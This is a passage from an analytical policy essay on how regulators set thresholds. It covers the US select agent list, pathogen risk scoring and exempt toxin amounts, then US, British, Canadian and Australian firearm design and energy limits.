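| Other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people | Burden on health care; decontamination; ease of production; ease of genetic alteration; stability in other materials |

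The act doesn't weight these criteria or set a passing score. An agent can qualify because it is very lethal even if it hardly spreads between people, as with anthrax.

Decisions about what to list therefore depend mostly on judgement. After the attacks of 2001, officials drew up a list of more than 80 agents and toxins. The CDC invited scientists to comment and made changes before completing the list in the autumn of 2002, according to Anderson's *Deadly Selections*. HHS must now review its part of the list at least every two years. It consults a committee of government scientists from bodies such as the Department of Defense, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, according to *HHS Seeks Comments on Bioterror Select Agents List* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2010). In 2020 the committee met seven times to consider public comments on possible changes.

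For years, outsiders could see the list but little of the reasoning behind it. Casadevall and Relman complained in 2010 that the exact criteria for listing were not public. They could cite only a published scheme that officials had used early on to identify the greatest threats. Its four main criteria were public health impact, potential for dissemination, public perception and the need for special preparation. Public perception can shift after a single news story, without any change in the microbe. HHS has since become more open, and its fifteen criteria do not include public perception. But *Trimming tiers* (2025), a study from Georgetown University, found no published criteria for removing an agent from the list.

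The Department of Agriculture considers treatments too, but its criteria also include economic impact and whether an agent appears on certain international lists. *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework*, a 2023 study of animal pathogens, describes economic and trade consequences as "of paramount importance" in these decisions. A virus that cannot infect people may therefore be a select agent because an outbreak would close export markets.

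### Tier 1

The select agent list grew from 46 agents and toxins in 1996 to 79 in 2008, and the regulations had no separate category for the most dangerous ones. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended shortening or stratifying the list, as The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review* reported. The government also had reason to worry about people who already had access, because investigators had traced the anthrax in the 2001 letters to what was presumably a federal laboratory.

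President Obama's *Executive Order 13546* (July 2010) directed the two departments to designate a subset of the list, called Tier 1, that presents "the greatest risk of deliberate misuse" and the most significant potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. The order also cited concern that the cost and complexity of the existing rules could discourage research, and it told the departments to consider shortening the list as well as dividing it.

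A panel with members from fifteen departments and agencies had four months to recommend which agents belonged in Tier 1. Occupational Health & Safety (2011) reported that the panel scored 82 agents and toxins against 20 criteria. The grounds for choosing an agent included its ability to cause mass casualties or economic devastation, how easily it spreads and how small a dose can infect. The panel also considered people's intentions, which studying the organism could not reveal. It used reports of threats to assess whether anyone had tried to use the agent as a weapon or was currently interested in doing so.

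CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) and a parallel rule from the Department of Agriculture put the new tier into the regulations. Tier 1 began with thirteen agents and toxins. The departments have since added two, one in 2017 and one in 2024, and have removed none.

Every laboratory that holds select agents must register, name a responsible person and keep written security and containment plans. Staff with access must pass background checks. For Tier 1, the laboratory must also:

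- assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and limit how many people have it
- restrict entry outside working hours and control visitors
- install extra physical barriers and intrusion detection
- brief staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour by colleagues
- enrol staff in an occupational health programme.

A pathogen's tier, unlike a nuclear material's security category, does not depend on the amount held, so a lab with one vial of a Tier 1 virus has the same duties as a lab with a freezer full of it.

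In 2024, HHS placed Nipah virus in Tier 1, although nine of the ten people who commented opposed this. The department cited the virus's ability to spread between people, its high fatality rate and the lasting neurological damage it can cause. The change added little burden because every laboratory registered for Nipah already had the required security in place for other Tier 1 agents it held.

The other case concerned the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin, which is in Tier 1. HHS had proposed moving the bacteria down from Tier 1, and it concluded that they did not meet the tier's standard because they were unlikely to cause public health outbreaks. Nine commenters agreed and three objected. The objectors pointed out that a single experiment can involve both the bacteria and the toxin, so staff would have to work out which rules applied at each step. HHS accepted this and kept the bacteria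 in Tier 1. Like the Federal Aviation Administration when it chose weight alone for drones, HHS preferred a less accurate threshold that people could follow.

*Trimming tiers* compares the fifteen Tier 1 agents with the rest of the list. Tier 1 agents had an average death rate without treatment of 48.4 per cent, against 24.0 per cent for the others, and there was evidence of past attempts to acquire or develop 80.0 per cent of them as weapons, against 52.1 per cent. Treatments were available for 73.3 per cent of Tier 1 agents but only 12.5 per cent of the others. This is surprising because the act treats the availability of treatments as a criterion, and one would expect treatable agents to be less likely to be in Tier 1. Developers had produced vaccines for 73.3 per cent of Tier 1 agents and 37.5 per cent of the others. The Georgetown researchers suggest that more resources went into vaccines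 for Tier 1 agents because people saw these agents as the greater threat. Even so, having a vaccine has not been enough to remove an agent from Tier 1. With only fifteen agents in Tier 1, the comparison has limited statistical power, and it cannot show which facts influenced the officials.

### Scoring 73 pathogens

Pillai and colleagues (2022), scientists from the Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Homeland Security, Sandia National Laboratories and a contractor, tried to make the judgement explicit in *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. They scored 73 pathogens against 15 criteria to see whether a numerical threshold could separate the select agents from the rest. Earlier reviews had relied on experts to rank the agents and had not covered pathogens outside the list. This study covered 36 agents then on the HHS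 list, nine former ones and others, including newly emerging pathogens.

For each pathogen, the team compiled a fact sheet from published research and gave it a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion, with 10 the greatest concern. Specialists in that pathogen then checked the data and the scores. The total is a weighted sum:

*A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₅a₁₅*

Here *a* is the pathogen's score on a criterion and *w* is that criterion's weight. Dividing the sum by the highest possible total gives a result between 0 and 1.

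To set the weights, the team asked 13 experts to rank the criteria by importance. Ten put the case fatality rate first. The experts disagreed most about long-term effects and about stability in air and other materials. Because they did not agree on the full order, the team sorted the criteria into three groups by average rank. The top five received a weight of 3, the next four a weight of 2 and the last six a weight of 1.

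Suppose a pathogen scores 6 on each of the top five criteria, 4 on each of the next four and 8 on each of the last six. Its weighted sum is (5 × 3 × 6) + (4 × 2 × 4) + (6 × 1 × 8) = 170 out of a maximum of 290, or 0.59. With equal weights it would be 0.63. The weighted result is lower because the pathogen's highest scores are on the criteria that the experts considered least important.

Some of the scores rested on very little evidence. Six of the 73 pathogens had fewer than ten known human cases, and one had none. For rare diseases, published cases tend to be the severe ones that hospitals report, while mild infections go unnoticed. To avoid treating a few severe cases as typical, the team changed the scoring definitions to give such pathogens low scores of 4 for severity and 2 for fatality. The experts who reviewed the change agreed with it. It is still a policy choice, because it makes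 a poorly understood pathogen look less dangerous than it might be. A more cautious regulator could have given these pathogens high scores instead.

### Looking for a natural break

Before weighting, the totals mostly followed the government's own classification:

| Group | Usual range of scores |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 select agents | 0.64 to 0.77 |
| Other select agents | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| Pathogens not on the list | 0.09 to 0.56 |

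The ranges overlap, so a pathogen with a score of 0.50 could be on the list or off it, and one with 0.67 could be in either tier. Three listed agents scored below the usual range for their group: the bacterium that causes epidemic typhus (0.35), a weakened anthrax strain called the Pasteur strain (0.31) and the botulism bacterium (0.44), which is in Tier 1. Pillai and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with no sharp break where a threshold would naturally go.

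Two pathogens may also reach the same total for opposite reasons, so the team split each total into two sub-scores and plotted one against the other. The first covered the criteria for producing an agent and exposing people to it, and the second covered the consequences of an attack and how far medicine and decontamination could limit them. Select agents should appear in the upper right of the plot, where both sub-scores are high.

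The team first drew the boundaries of this region by eye. With the 3:2:1 weights, lines at 0.41 on the horizontal axis and 0.42 on the vertical excluded every unlisted pathogen, but also eight listed ones. Some pathogens scored so close to the lines that a small shift would have reclassified them. Boundaries drawn this way also prove little, because the person drawing them can see where the listed agents are.

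To put the threshold on a firmer basis, the team invented four test agents that clearly did not belong on the list. The first was harmless to humans, the second caused only mild, non-fatal illness, and the third could not infect people through breathing or eating. The fourth had the limitations of both the second and the third. The team gave each agent the highest possible scores on almost every other criterion. A sound threshold should exclude all four despite those scores.

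The team then randomly generated thousands of sets of weights, in which the most important criteria could count for up to 100 times as much as the least important. It looked for boundaries that left as much room as possible for select agents while excluding the test agents under nearly all of these weights. The best pair of cut-offs, 0.36 on the horizontal axis and 0.56 on the vertical, excluded all four test agents under 97 per cent of the sets of weights.

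Among the real pathogens, 20 fell inside the region under every remaining set of weights, and another six did so under more than 45 per cent of the sets. Only two others ever entered it, one under 9.6 per cent of the sets and the other under 0.6 per cent. When the criteria were grouped differently, with three in the top group, three in the middle and nine at the bottom, 26 pathogens also fell inside the region often, and the rest did so far less often. So although the scores form a continuum, the classification hardly depends on the exact weights, which is useful because the experts had not agreed on them.

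The eight listed agents that fell outside were the Pasteur strain of anthrax, certain subtypes of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, three species of *Brucella*, and the bacteria that cause typhus, Q fever and botulism. HHS had asked in 2020 whether to remove all eight. It has since removed the three *Brucella* species but kept the other five despite their low scores.

Pillai and colleagues treat the close match between their results and the government's decisions as a reason to trust the method. The match is better evidence that the list is consistent with its own criteria than that the criteria measure danger correctly, because the team took most of those criteria from the program that maintains the list, and specialists identified by the same program reviewed the scores. The companion study of 41 animal pathogens, which used 21 criteria, found no clear break in the scores either and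 concluded that experts would still have to decide where to set the threshold.

### The logic tree

A weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others. A pathogen that is very stable and easy to grow could have a fairly high total even if it made nobody seriously ill. In practice, one missing property may be enough to make an attack unworkable, regardless of the other scores.

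The team therefore built a second method, a logic tree with nine criteria. A pathogen must pass a threshold on every criterion to remain a candidate for the list, so a single low score, typically 0 or 2 out of 10, rules it out. Both methods excluded the same eight listed agents, although they could have disagreed about pathogens that scored low on one criterion and high on many others.

The tree also includes a question about clinical prevalence, meaning how common the pathogen already is among patients, and about how regulation would affect public health. This question doesn't measure how dangerous the pathogen is. It was included because of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. If the government had made the virus a select agent during the pandemic, hospitals, test manufacturers and vaccine developers would have had to work under the select agent rules, which would have obstructed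 the response to a virus that was already circulating widely. Diagnostic laboratories have an exemption, but an unregistered laboratory must still destroy the samples it identifies or transfer them to a registered one.

Casadevall and Relman had anticipated this problem ten years earlier. The SARS virus was not on the list in 2003, and scientists contained that year's outbreak within months, partly by sharing samples quickly across borders. Casadevall and Relman doubted that the same response would be possible for a listed agent, because officials would lose days deciding which rules to relax. HHS added the SARS virus to the list in 2012 anyway. By then it was no longer spreading among people, so listing it harmed patients much less than listing SARS-CoV-2 would have. In November 2021 the department listed laboratory-made hybrids that give SARS-CoV-2 virulence factors from the SARS virus,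 but left ordinary SARS-CoV-2 unregulated.

### Exempt amounts of toxin

Living agents have no minimum quantity, because a small sample can multiply. Toxins cannot reproduce, so the regulations can set an amount below which a holder need not register. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* gives the current limits:

| Toxin | Largest exempt amount |
|---|---|
| Abrin | 1,000 mg |
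| Botulinum neurotoxins | 1 mg |
| Conotoxins (short, paralytic alpha type) | 200 mg |
| Diacetoxyscirpenol | 10,000 mg |
| Ricin | 1,000 mg |
| Saxitoxin | 500 mg |
| Staphylococcal enterotoxins (subtypes A to E) | 100 mg |
| T-2 toxin | 10,000 mg |
| Tetrodotoxin | 500 mg |

The limit applies to the total amount controlled by one principal investigator (the scientist who leads a research group), treating physician, veterinarian, manufacturer or distributor. It applies at all times, so a laboratory cannot exceed it even briefly.

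Toxin amounts below the limit in effect fall into a lower regulatory tier, which requires no registration but still imposes some duties. Anyone who transfers an exempt toxin must check and record who is receiving it and what legitimate need they claim. They must also report suspicious activity to the CDC, which can inspect the records without warning.

The agencies have published only a brief explanation of these numbers. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the proposal that preceded that year's changes, explains that they are based on each toxin's potency and on how much a person could hold without threatening public safety or raising concern about a weapon with widespread effects. The Department of Homeland Security estimated the second factor by modelling attacks in which people inhaled or swallowed different amounts.

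*The development and use of decision support framework for informing selection*, a study by scientists from the same agencies, proposes a more exact criterion, with limits set below the level that would trigger a significant public health response. In the modelled attacks, this meant an amount that would expose up to ten people by inhalation, or up to a hundred through food or drink, to a dose that poisons or kills half of those who receive it. Much like the 250-gram limit for drones, the limit combines an estimate of physical harm with a decision about how much harm the health system could handle.

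The permitted amounts have risen over time. A guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs shows that in 2008 the limit was 100 milligrams for ricin, abrin and saxitoxin, 5 milligrams for staphylococcal enterotoxins and half a milligram for botulinum toxins. The toxins have not become weaker since then, so the increases reflect a new judgement about how much to permit. HHS (2017) changed the amounts but otherwise left the list alone. The CDC later acknowledged that it had "inadvertently" failed to propose an increase for conotoxins, which come from marine snails, although their lethal doses were comparable to those of toxins with much higher limits. Because of this oversight, one of the nine thresholds was lower than the agency's own reasoning supported for several years, until the 2024 rule raised it from 100 to 200 milligrams.

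### The case for a much shorter list

Casadevall and Relman wanted the government to cut the list to "just a handful of the most problematic agents", and gave smallpox virus as an example that almost everyone would keep. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so controlling the laboratories that hold the virus controls nearly all access to it. The same is true to a lesser degree of viruses that are hard to obtain outside laboratories. But many listed agents occur in the environment, and for those the rules may only slow a determined person down.

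Their second argument was that a list of microbes leaves out the people the microbes infect. Smallpox would have made a poor weapon when governments vaccinated everyone against it. Polio could become a more effective one if countries eradicate it and then stop vaccinating. They also noted that HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis are not on the list, although both have done far more damage than most listed agents. They wanted regulators to explain the value judgements behind the choice of agents, not to add these two.

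They also pointed out that a lack of vaccines and treatments makes an agent more likely to be listed, and the rules that follow may hold back the research needed to develop them. The appeals process has a similar flaw, since a scientist trying to prove a strain harmless may have to do the experiments under the full select agent rules. They also feared that any list encourages complacency about whatever is not on it. They accepted that a shorter list would still have many of these problems, but thought it would focus enforcement and free research on everything else from the rules.

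After the 2010 order, the government modestly cut the list, from 79 agents to 66, and put thirteen of those in Tier 1. The tier resembles the handful that Casadevall and Relman had in mind, except that the other agents remained regulated.

There is a good legal reason to keep more than a handful of agents on the list. As the two authors acknowledged, a list lets prosecutors act against unregistered possession without having to prove intent. Prosecutors in the Ohio plague case of 1995 had no such law. If most agents were removed, prosecutors would lose that power for each of them, and laboratory safety for those agents would be left to guidance that lacks the force of the select agent regulations.

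Pillai and colleagues answered part of the criticism by including existing immunity among their criteria. They were also open about the value judgement that keeps HIV off the list, though it can be disputed. Their scales focus on sudden attacks on large numbers of people through air or food, so sexually transmitted infections and slow, chronic diseases score low.

Their results narrow the disagreement over how long the list should be, but don't settle it. The top group is mainly Tier 1 agents, the lowest group is mostly pathogens that are not on the list, and the middle group is lower-risk agents that are mostly on it. Few people would argue about the top and lowest groups. Dropping the middle group would bring the list close to what Casadevall and Relman proposed, but Pillai and colleagues left whether those agents need controls as a question for further work. Scores alone cannot answer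 it, because the case for a shorter list depends on how much research is lost to the controls, and the team left costs out of the analysis.

The argument came up again in the 2024 review, when one commenter urged HHS to replace the "list-based program" with a "tiered, risk-based program" that could deal with unknown and engineered organisms. According to the Federal Register, HHS replied that it already takes transmissibility into account and might consider additional tiers at its next review. HHS could not drop the list because the statute requires one.

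## Thresholds written as design features: firearms

Almost any gun can kill, so a law that strictly controlled every lethal firearm would treat a farmer's shotgun like a machine gun. To avoid this, US federal law identifies the guns that Congress considers too dangerous for ordinary ownership by design features, such as a short barrel or the ability to keep firing while the shooter holds down the trigger. This section calls a regulatory trigger a "legal trigger" to distinguish it from the trigger on a gun.

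### The bill of 1934

Attorney General Homer Cummings presented the bill that became the National Firearms Act to a House committee in April 1934. In the hearings (U.S. House of Representatives, 1934), he estimated that at least 500,000 criminals had deadly weapons, twice the combined strength of the army and navy. But he left ordinary rifles and shotguns out of the bill because "there would manifestly be a good deal of objection" to including them.

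The bill covered pistols, revolvers, shotguns with barrels under 16 inches (41 centimetres), any other gun that a person could conceal, silencers for these weapons, and machine guns. Cummings assumed that criminals would never apply for the required papers. An officer who caught a criminal with a listed weapon would only have to ask for his permit, and prosecutors could avoid "an elaborate trial".

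Congress did not keep two of the bill's numbers. Cummings reported that experts preferred 18 or even 20 inches as the limit for shotguns, and Congress chose 18. The bill also defined a machine gun as a weapon designed to fire 12 or more shots, automatically or semi-automatically, without reloading. A semi-automatic gun reloads itself but fires only once for each pull of the trigger. Representative Hatton Sumners asked whether an unscrupulous manufacturer might cut the number to 11. Cummings did not expect this, because Colt, the only maker of the submachine guns that gangsters used, had been cooperative.

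The final act defined a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", so a smaller magazine could not exempt a gun. The new wording also excluded guns that fire once per pull, however many rounds they hold.

### Why handguns left the bill and short barrels stayed

Handguns took up most of the hearings. Stephen Halbrook, a lawyer who litigates for gun rights, recounts the debate in *The Power to Tax, The Second Amendment* (2025). Cummings's assistant Joseph Keenan testified that police raids on gangsters usually turned up a machine gun and always several handguns. The Justice Department offered to exempt .22-calibre handguns, which people used for target practice. Milton Reckord of the National Rifle Association said his organisation would not oppose the bill if Congress deleted the words "pistols and revolvers", and warned that otherwise the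 law would turn 15 million sportsmen into criminals. Another witness compared the proposal to Prohibition, which had ended months before.

Congress deleted the words. The committee explained, in a passage reprinted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Taxation and Regulation of Firearms* (1934), that a citizen could justifiably keep a handgun for protection, but that only a law officer had reason to own a machine gun or sawed-off shotgun.

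That decision removed much of the reason for the limits on barrel length. According to an opinion article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, legislators had included short rifles and shotguns to stop people from evading the handgun controls. Once handguns were exempt, a person who wanted a concealable weapon could buy a pistol.

There were still arguments for restricting sawed-off shotguns. Cummings called them among the most dangerous and deadly weapons, and the Senate Finance Committee (1952) later reported that they had become criminals' favourite offensive weapon because the act had made machine guns hard to obtain.

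The rifle limit had much less justification. The original bill did not mention rifles. Representative Harold Knutson, whose Minnesota constituents hunted deer, suggested adding those with barrels under 18 inches. Cummings replied that the bill would not interfere with hunting rifles as long as it left them out, but he did not object to the addition. Halbrook thinks Knutson wanted to prevent anyone from treating a long hunting rifle as a concealable weapon. He calls the inclusion of short rifles accidental, noting that no witness described them as crime weapons and that trappers had long used a Winchester with a 14-inch barrel. Halbrook is not neutral, since he wants Congress to remove short rifles from the act, but the transcript supports him on this point. The exchange lasted a few sentences, and neither man offered evidence about crime.

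### From 18 inches to 16

Congress lowered the barrel-length limit for rifles in 1960. The Senate Finance Committee's *Tax on Firearms* (1960) explained that several popular sporting rifles had barrels just under 18 inches, which put them under the same controls as gangsters' weapons. Rifles of .22 calibre or smaller already had a 16-inch limit, and the bill extended it to all rifles. Gun collectors and rifle associations had worked out the proposal with tax officials and law enforcement agencies.

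There was little evidence on how the change would affect crime. The Treasury told the committee that it was "not entirely clear" whether it would do harm. An association of police chiefs had polled its members on whether criminals would use rifles with barrels between 16 and 18 inches, and they were divided. The equipment that legitimate users wanted strongly influenced the threshold, as it did the 20 per cent limit for uranium.

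*Public Law 86-478* (U.S. Congress, 1960) set the barrel-length limits at 16 inches for rifles and 18 for shotguns. It also covered any weapon made from a rifle or shotgun if the weapon's overall length was under 26 inches (66 centimetres). The committee supported this addition because officials would no longer have to decide whether a shortened gun was concealable. In Kaplow's terms, Congress replaced part of a standard with a rule.

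The committee doubted that criminals made much use of disguised and other unusual guns, since they could buy a pistol or revolver that the act did not cover. The same reasoning could apply to short rifles, but Congress kept the barrel-length limit for them and repeated it in the Gun Control Act of 1968.

### Four kinds of legal trigger

By 1994 federal law identified dangerous guns in four ways:

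| Legal trigger | Wording in the law | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Fires "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger" | Machine gun |
| Dimension | Rifle barrel under 16 inches or shotgun barrel under 18; bore "more than one-half inch in diameter" | Short-barrelled weapon; destructive device |
| Purpose | "Generally recognized as particularly suitable for or readily adaptable to sporting purposes" | Import allowed |
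| Feature count | Takes a detachable magazine and has "at least 2 of" five listed features | Banned semi-automatic rifle |

The half-inch bore limit dates from 1968, when Congress was worried about surplus anti-tank guns and similar military weapons reaching the public. It put them in a new category of "destructive devices", along with bombs and grenades. The limit allows .50-calibre rifles but would have covered most shotguns, because the common 12-gauge has a bore of about 0.73 inches. Congress therefore exempted shotguns that officials found particularly suitable for sport. In 1994 the government decided that three high-capacity models, including one sold as the Street Sweeper, did not qualify, so they became destructive devices even though their design had not changed.

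Congress also used sport as a test for imports. Lee Harvey Oswald had shot President Kennedy with an Italian military rifle bought by mail order, and legislators wanted to stop imports of surplus weapons and cheap handguns. The law did not define "sporting purposes", so officials created a form for handguns that awards points for features such as length, weight and safety devices. A pistol needs 75 points to qualify for import.

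In 1989, after a gunman killed five children at a school in Stockton, California, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) stopped imports of 43 types of semi-automatic rifle that it judged unsuitable for sport. It counted hunting and organised target shooting as sports, but not casual shooting at cans. American factories could keep making similar rifles because the test applied only to imports.

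The assault weapons ban of 1994 covered domestic production too. It named certain models, and it also banned any semi-automatic rifle that could take a detachable magazine and had at least two of these features:

- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that protrudes conspicuously beneath the action
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel designed to take one
- a grenade launcher.

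Pistols and shotguns had their own lists. The House Judiciary Committee argued that such features made a weapon easier to conceal or to control during rapid fire, and that together they made it more lethal. Opponents called the features cosmetic because none of them changes the force of a bullet. Adding a bayonet mount to a legal rifle with a pistol grip made it illegal, although bayonets are rarely used in American crime. Manufacturers soon sold versions of the banned guns with fewer of the listed features.

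The same law banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds, until the ban expired in September 2004. The reasoning was that people can escape or intervene while a shooter reloads. In December 1993 a gunman killed six people on a Long Island commuter train before passengers overpowered him as he reloaded. Such cases support having a limit, but they don't show that it should be ten. New York later prohibited loading more than seven rounds into a magazine, but federal courts struck that rule down while upholding the state's ban on magazines that hold more than ten.

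### Limits on energy

A few countries measure muzzle energy, which reflects a gun's capacity to injure more closely than design features do. Muzzle energy is the kinetic energy of a projectile as it leaves the barrel, or half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. A 0.2-gram plastic pellet travelling at 100 metres per second has one joule of kinetic energy.

| Muzzle energy | What happens above it |
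|---|---|
| 1 joule | UK law treats a barrelled weapon as lethal |
| 6 foot-pounds (8.1 joules) | British law generally prohibits an air pistol |
| 12 foot-pounds (16.3 joules) | An air rifle needs a full firearm certificate in Britain |
| 10,000 joules | Canada prohibits the gun |

British firearms law had long applied to "lethal" barrelled weapons without giving a number, so courts had to ask whether a weapon could cause an injury from which someone might die. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a threshold of one joule in 2015, and Parliament adopted it in 2017. This leaves a safety margin, since Home Office guidance had put the lowest energy at which a pellet could pierce even an eye at one foot-pound, or about 1.35 joules, and cited newer evidence for a figure between 2.2 and 3.0 joules. Parliament exempted airsoft guns, which fire plastic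 pellets in games, up to 1.3 joules for automatic ones and 2.5 joules for others.

The limits for air weapons, which date from 1969, instead separate ordinary ones from those that the rules call "specially dangerous", whose owners must satisfy the police individually. An air rifle at the limit has about sixteen times the energy at which a weapon legally counts as lethal, so the limit does not mark the point below which air rifles are safe. Scotland decided that this was too lenient. An air-gun pellet had killed a two-year-old boy in Glasgow in 2005, and since the end of 2016 Scottish law has required a certificate for most air weapons above one joule.

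Canada introduced its limit in May 2020, less than two weeks after a gunman in Nova Scotia killed 22 people. The government banned about 1,500 models, along with any gun that could fire a shot with more than 10,000 joules of energy or had a bore of 20 millimetres or more. A typical deer rifle produces between 3,000 and 4,000 joules, and a .50-calibre rifle more than 15,000, so the Canadian limit prohibits rifles that the American half-inch rule allows. The limit has little to do with the energy needed to kill a person, which is far lower. It reflects a judgement about purpose, since the government's formal ground was that the banned weapons were not reasonable for hunting or sport.

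Energy is also harder to measure than length, because it depends on the ammunition as well as the gun. Even the Canadian bore limit needed clarification, because some shotgun owners feared that it covered common 12-gauge guns. Officials had to explain where along the barrel to measure the bore.

### Bump stocks and *Garland v. Cargill*

Ninety years after Congress dropped the 12-shot test, the Supreme Court heard a case about the wording that replaced it. The case concerned bump stocks, accessories that use a semi-automatic rifle's recoil to help the shooter work the trigger very quickly. ATF had concluded on more than ten occasions that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks to fire hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Bills to ban the devices failed in Congress. In 2018 ATF changed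 its interpretation and ordered owners to destroy or surrender the devices within 90 days.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that interpretation by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). The majority reasoned that the trigger must still be released and reset between shots, so each shot is a separate "function of the trigger". It added that the weapon does not fire automatically, because the shooter must keep pushing it forward with the other hand.

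The government had argued that this reading would "exalt artifice above reality" and make the machine gun ban easy to evade. The majority replied that a court may avoid a reading that makes a law useless, but the ban would be far from useless without bump stocks. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought an ordinary reader would call a rifle with a bump stock a machine gun, because one pull of the trigger starts continuous fire as long as the shooter keeps pushing forward. Justice Alito agreed with the majority about the text but pointed out that Congress could amend the law. Congress has not done so, and ATF (2026) removed bump stocks from its regulations in May.

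### The rule on stabilising braces

The dispute over pistol braces arose from a definition that is less exact than it looks. A rifle with a 15-inch barrel falls under the National Firearms Act, but a pistol with the same barrel does not. The law defines a rifle partly as a weapon "intended to be fired from the shoulder", so classifying a gun requires judging intention as well as measuring the barrel.

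A stabilising brace attaches to the back of a large pistol and helps the shooter hold it steady against the forearm. Many braces also work as shoulder stocks. ATF first proposed a worksheet that would assign points to a weapon's features, but dropped the points after public comment. Its 2023 final rule listed factors to weigh instead, including the weapon's weight and length, the maker's marketing and how people were likely to use it. In its published answers to owners, ATF said it had no list of braces that would turn a pistol into a short-barrelled rifle, though it would provide examples of complete weapons.

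Owners of affected guns could face prosecution if they misjudged the factors. A federal court struck the rule down nationwide as arbitrary and capricious, according to ATF's *Information Regarding Pending NFA Forbearance Applicants*. An appeals court also blocked the rule and found it vague, according to The Capitolist's *Florida-backed challenge succeeds as Eighth Circuit blocks ATF's pistol brace rule*. In an April 2026 letter, a group of senators complained that ATF was still applying the theory behind the rule (Office of Senator Cassidy, 2026). ATF then proposed deleting the criteria. Its proposal, *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached "Stabilizing Braces"*, notes that the rule had rarely been in effect.

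### Precise features or broad standards

Supporters of precise features mainly argue that people should know in advance whether they are committing a crime. In a letter about ATF's rules on braces and unfinished gun parts, the Office of Senator Schmitt (2026) objected that "indeterminate standards" denied owners adequate notice and discouraged them from exercising a constitutional right. Courts take this concern seriously. Halbrook, who won a 1992 Supreme Court case on the definition of a short-barrelled rifle, stresses that judges must resolve real ambiguity in the act in favour of the citizen. Another question is who should decide. Senator Dianne Feinstein wanted to ban bump stocks, but she warned in 2018 that only legislation could do it.

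Supporters of functional standards focus on what a weapon does in use. They argue that people near a gunman face the same danger whether or not his trigger resets between shots, and that a brace that works as a shoulder stock should count as one regardless of its label. Like Sumners in 1934, they also expect manufacturers to design around any fixed description.

Even precisely worded thresholds require judgement to apply. *Reform the NFA determination process* (2020), by the American gun-control organisation Giffords, describes how a technical branch of ATF decides which category a weapon belongs to. ATF publishes some of its rulings but sends others only to the people who asked for them, so other manufacturers and owners cannot see how it has interpreted the same words.

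The bump stock rule failed because ATF tried to extend a precise definition without new legislation, and the brace rule failed because its criteria left owners unsure whether their weapons were covered. These failures do not settle the argument, because a legislature could avoid both problems by writing a functional test, such as a maximum rate of fire, and saying how to measure it. The legislature would still have to choose the limit, and rate of fire depends partly on the shooter.

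### Rulings and reforms of 2026

Most of the dimensions set in 1934 and 1960 no longer have much effect in federal practice. Congress had based the act on its power to tax, and in 2025 it cut the tax on short-barrelled weapons and silencers to zero. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, James Wesley Hendrix, ruled that without the tax the registration rules for these weapons had lost their constitutional basis. The government had defended the rules by describing the weapons as particularly dangerous and open to criminal misuse, according to Waugh (2025), in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives*.

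The ruling applied only to the plaintiffs, who included several gun-rights groups and their members. Gun Owners of America called it one of the greatest Second Amendment victories in a century, while a lawyer for Everytown for Gun Safety called it "the antithesis of public safety" (Diaz, 2026, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*). On 9 October the Justice Department announced that it would not appeal and would extend the result to everyone. ATF will not enforce registration for short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, silencers or the act's category of other concealable guns, under guidance it issued that day (ATF, 2026). Machine guns and destructive devices remain fully covered. The barrel limits are still in the statute, so a later administration could try to enforce them again. Neither the ruling nor the announcement rested on new evidence about how dangerous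 a short barrel is.

Australia, which has been tightening its rules, relies less on separating exceptional weapons from ordinary ones, because every gun owner needs a licence and a "genuine reason" for having a gun, which does not include self-defence. The gun's design features determine how strong the reason must be. Under the National Firearms Agreement of 1996, adopted after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, a semi-automatic .22 rifle that holds up to ten rounds is in Category C, which is open mainly to farmers. One that holds more is in Category D, which is closed to almost all private owners.

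In December 2025 gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Federal, state and territory leaders signed an updated firearms agreement on 26 August 2026, the first revision since 2017. According to Xinhua's *Australian leaders sign agreement to strengthen gun laws* (2026), it limits firearms licences to Australian citizens and bans making 3D-printed guns and possessing or distributing materials for making them. These changes concern who owns a gun and how it is made rather than the features of the finished gun.

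New South Wales has also limited how many guns one person may own and expects to remove up to 274,000 from circulation, according to the Hawkesbury Gazette's *NSW Gun Laws Tighten as Massive Buyback Looms* (2026). By late August, only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had agreed to buy back guns.

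## What counts toward a threshold: parts, equipment and combined holdings

A law on machine guns or smallpox virus is easier to apply to a complete gun or a live virus than to a nearly finished gun, a stretch of viral DNA or a machine that can make the controlled item. Quantity limits raise a similar problem when one person has several small amounts that together exceed the limit. A rule that ignores all these cases is easy to evade, but one that covers every component and every gene burdens hardware shops and hospital laboratories.

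### The part that counts as the gun

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone in the business of making, importing or selling firearms to have a federal licence, keep records of sales and run background checks on buyers. Makers and importers must also mark each gun with a serial number.

The act defines a firearm as any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition also includes the weapon's "frame or receiver", the part that houses the firing mechanism, so a receiver sold separately counts as a firearm even though it cannot fire anything by itself. Federal law generally lets people buy barrels, stocks and grips without a background check.

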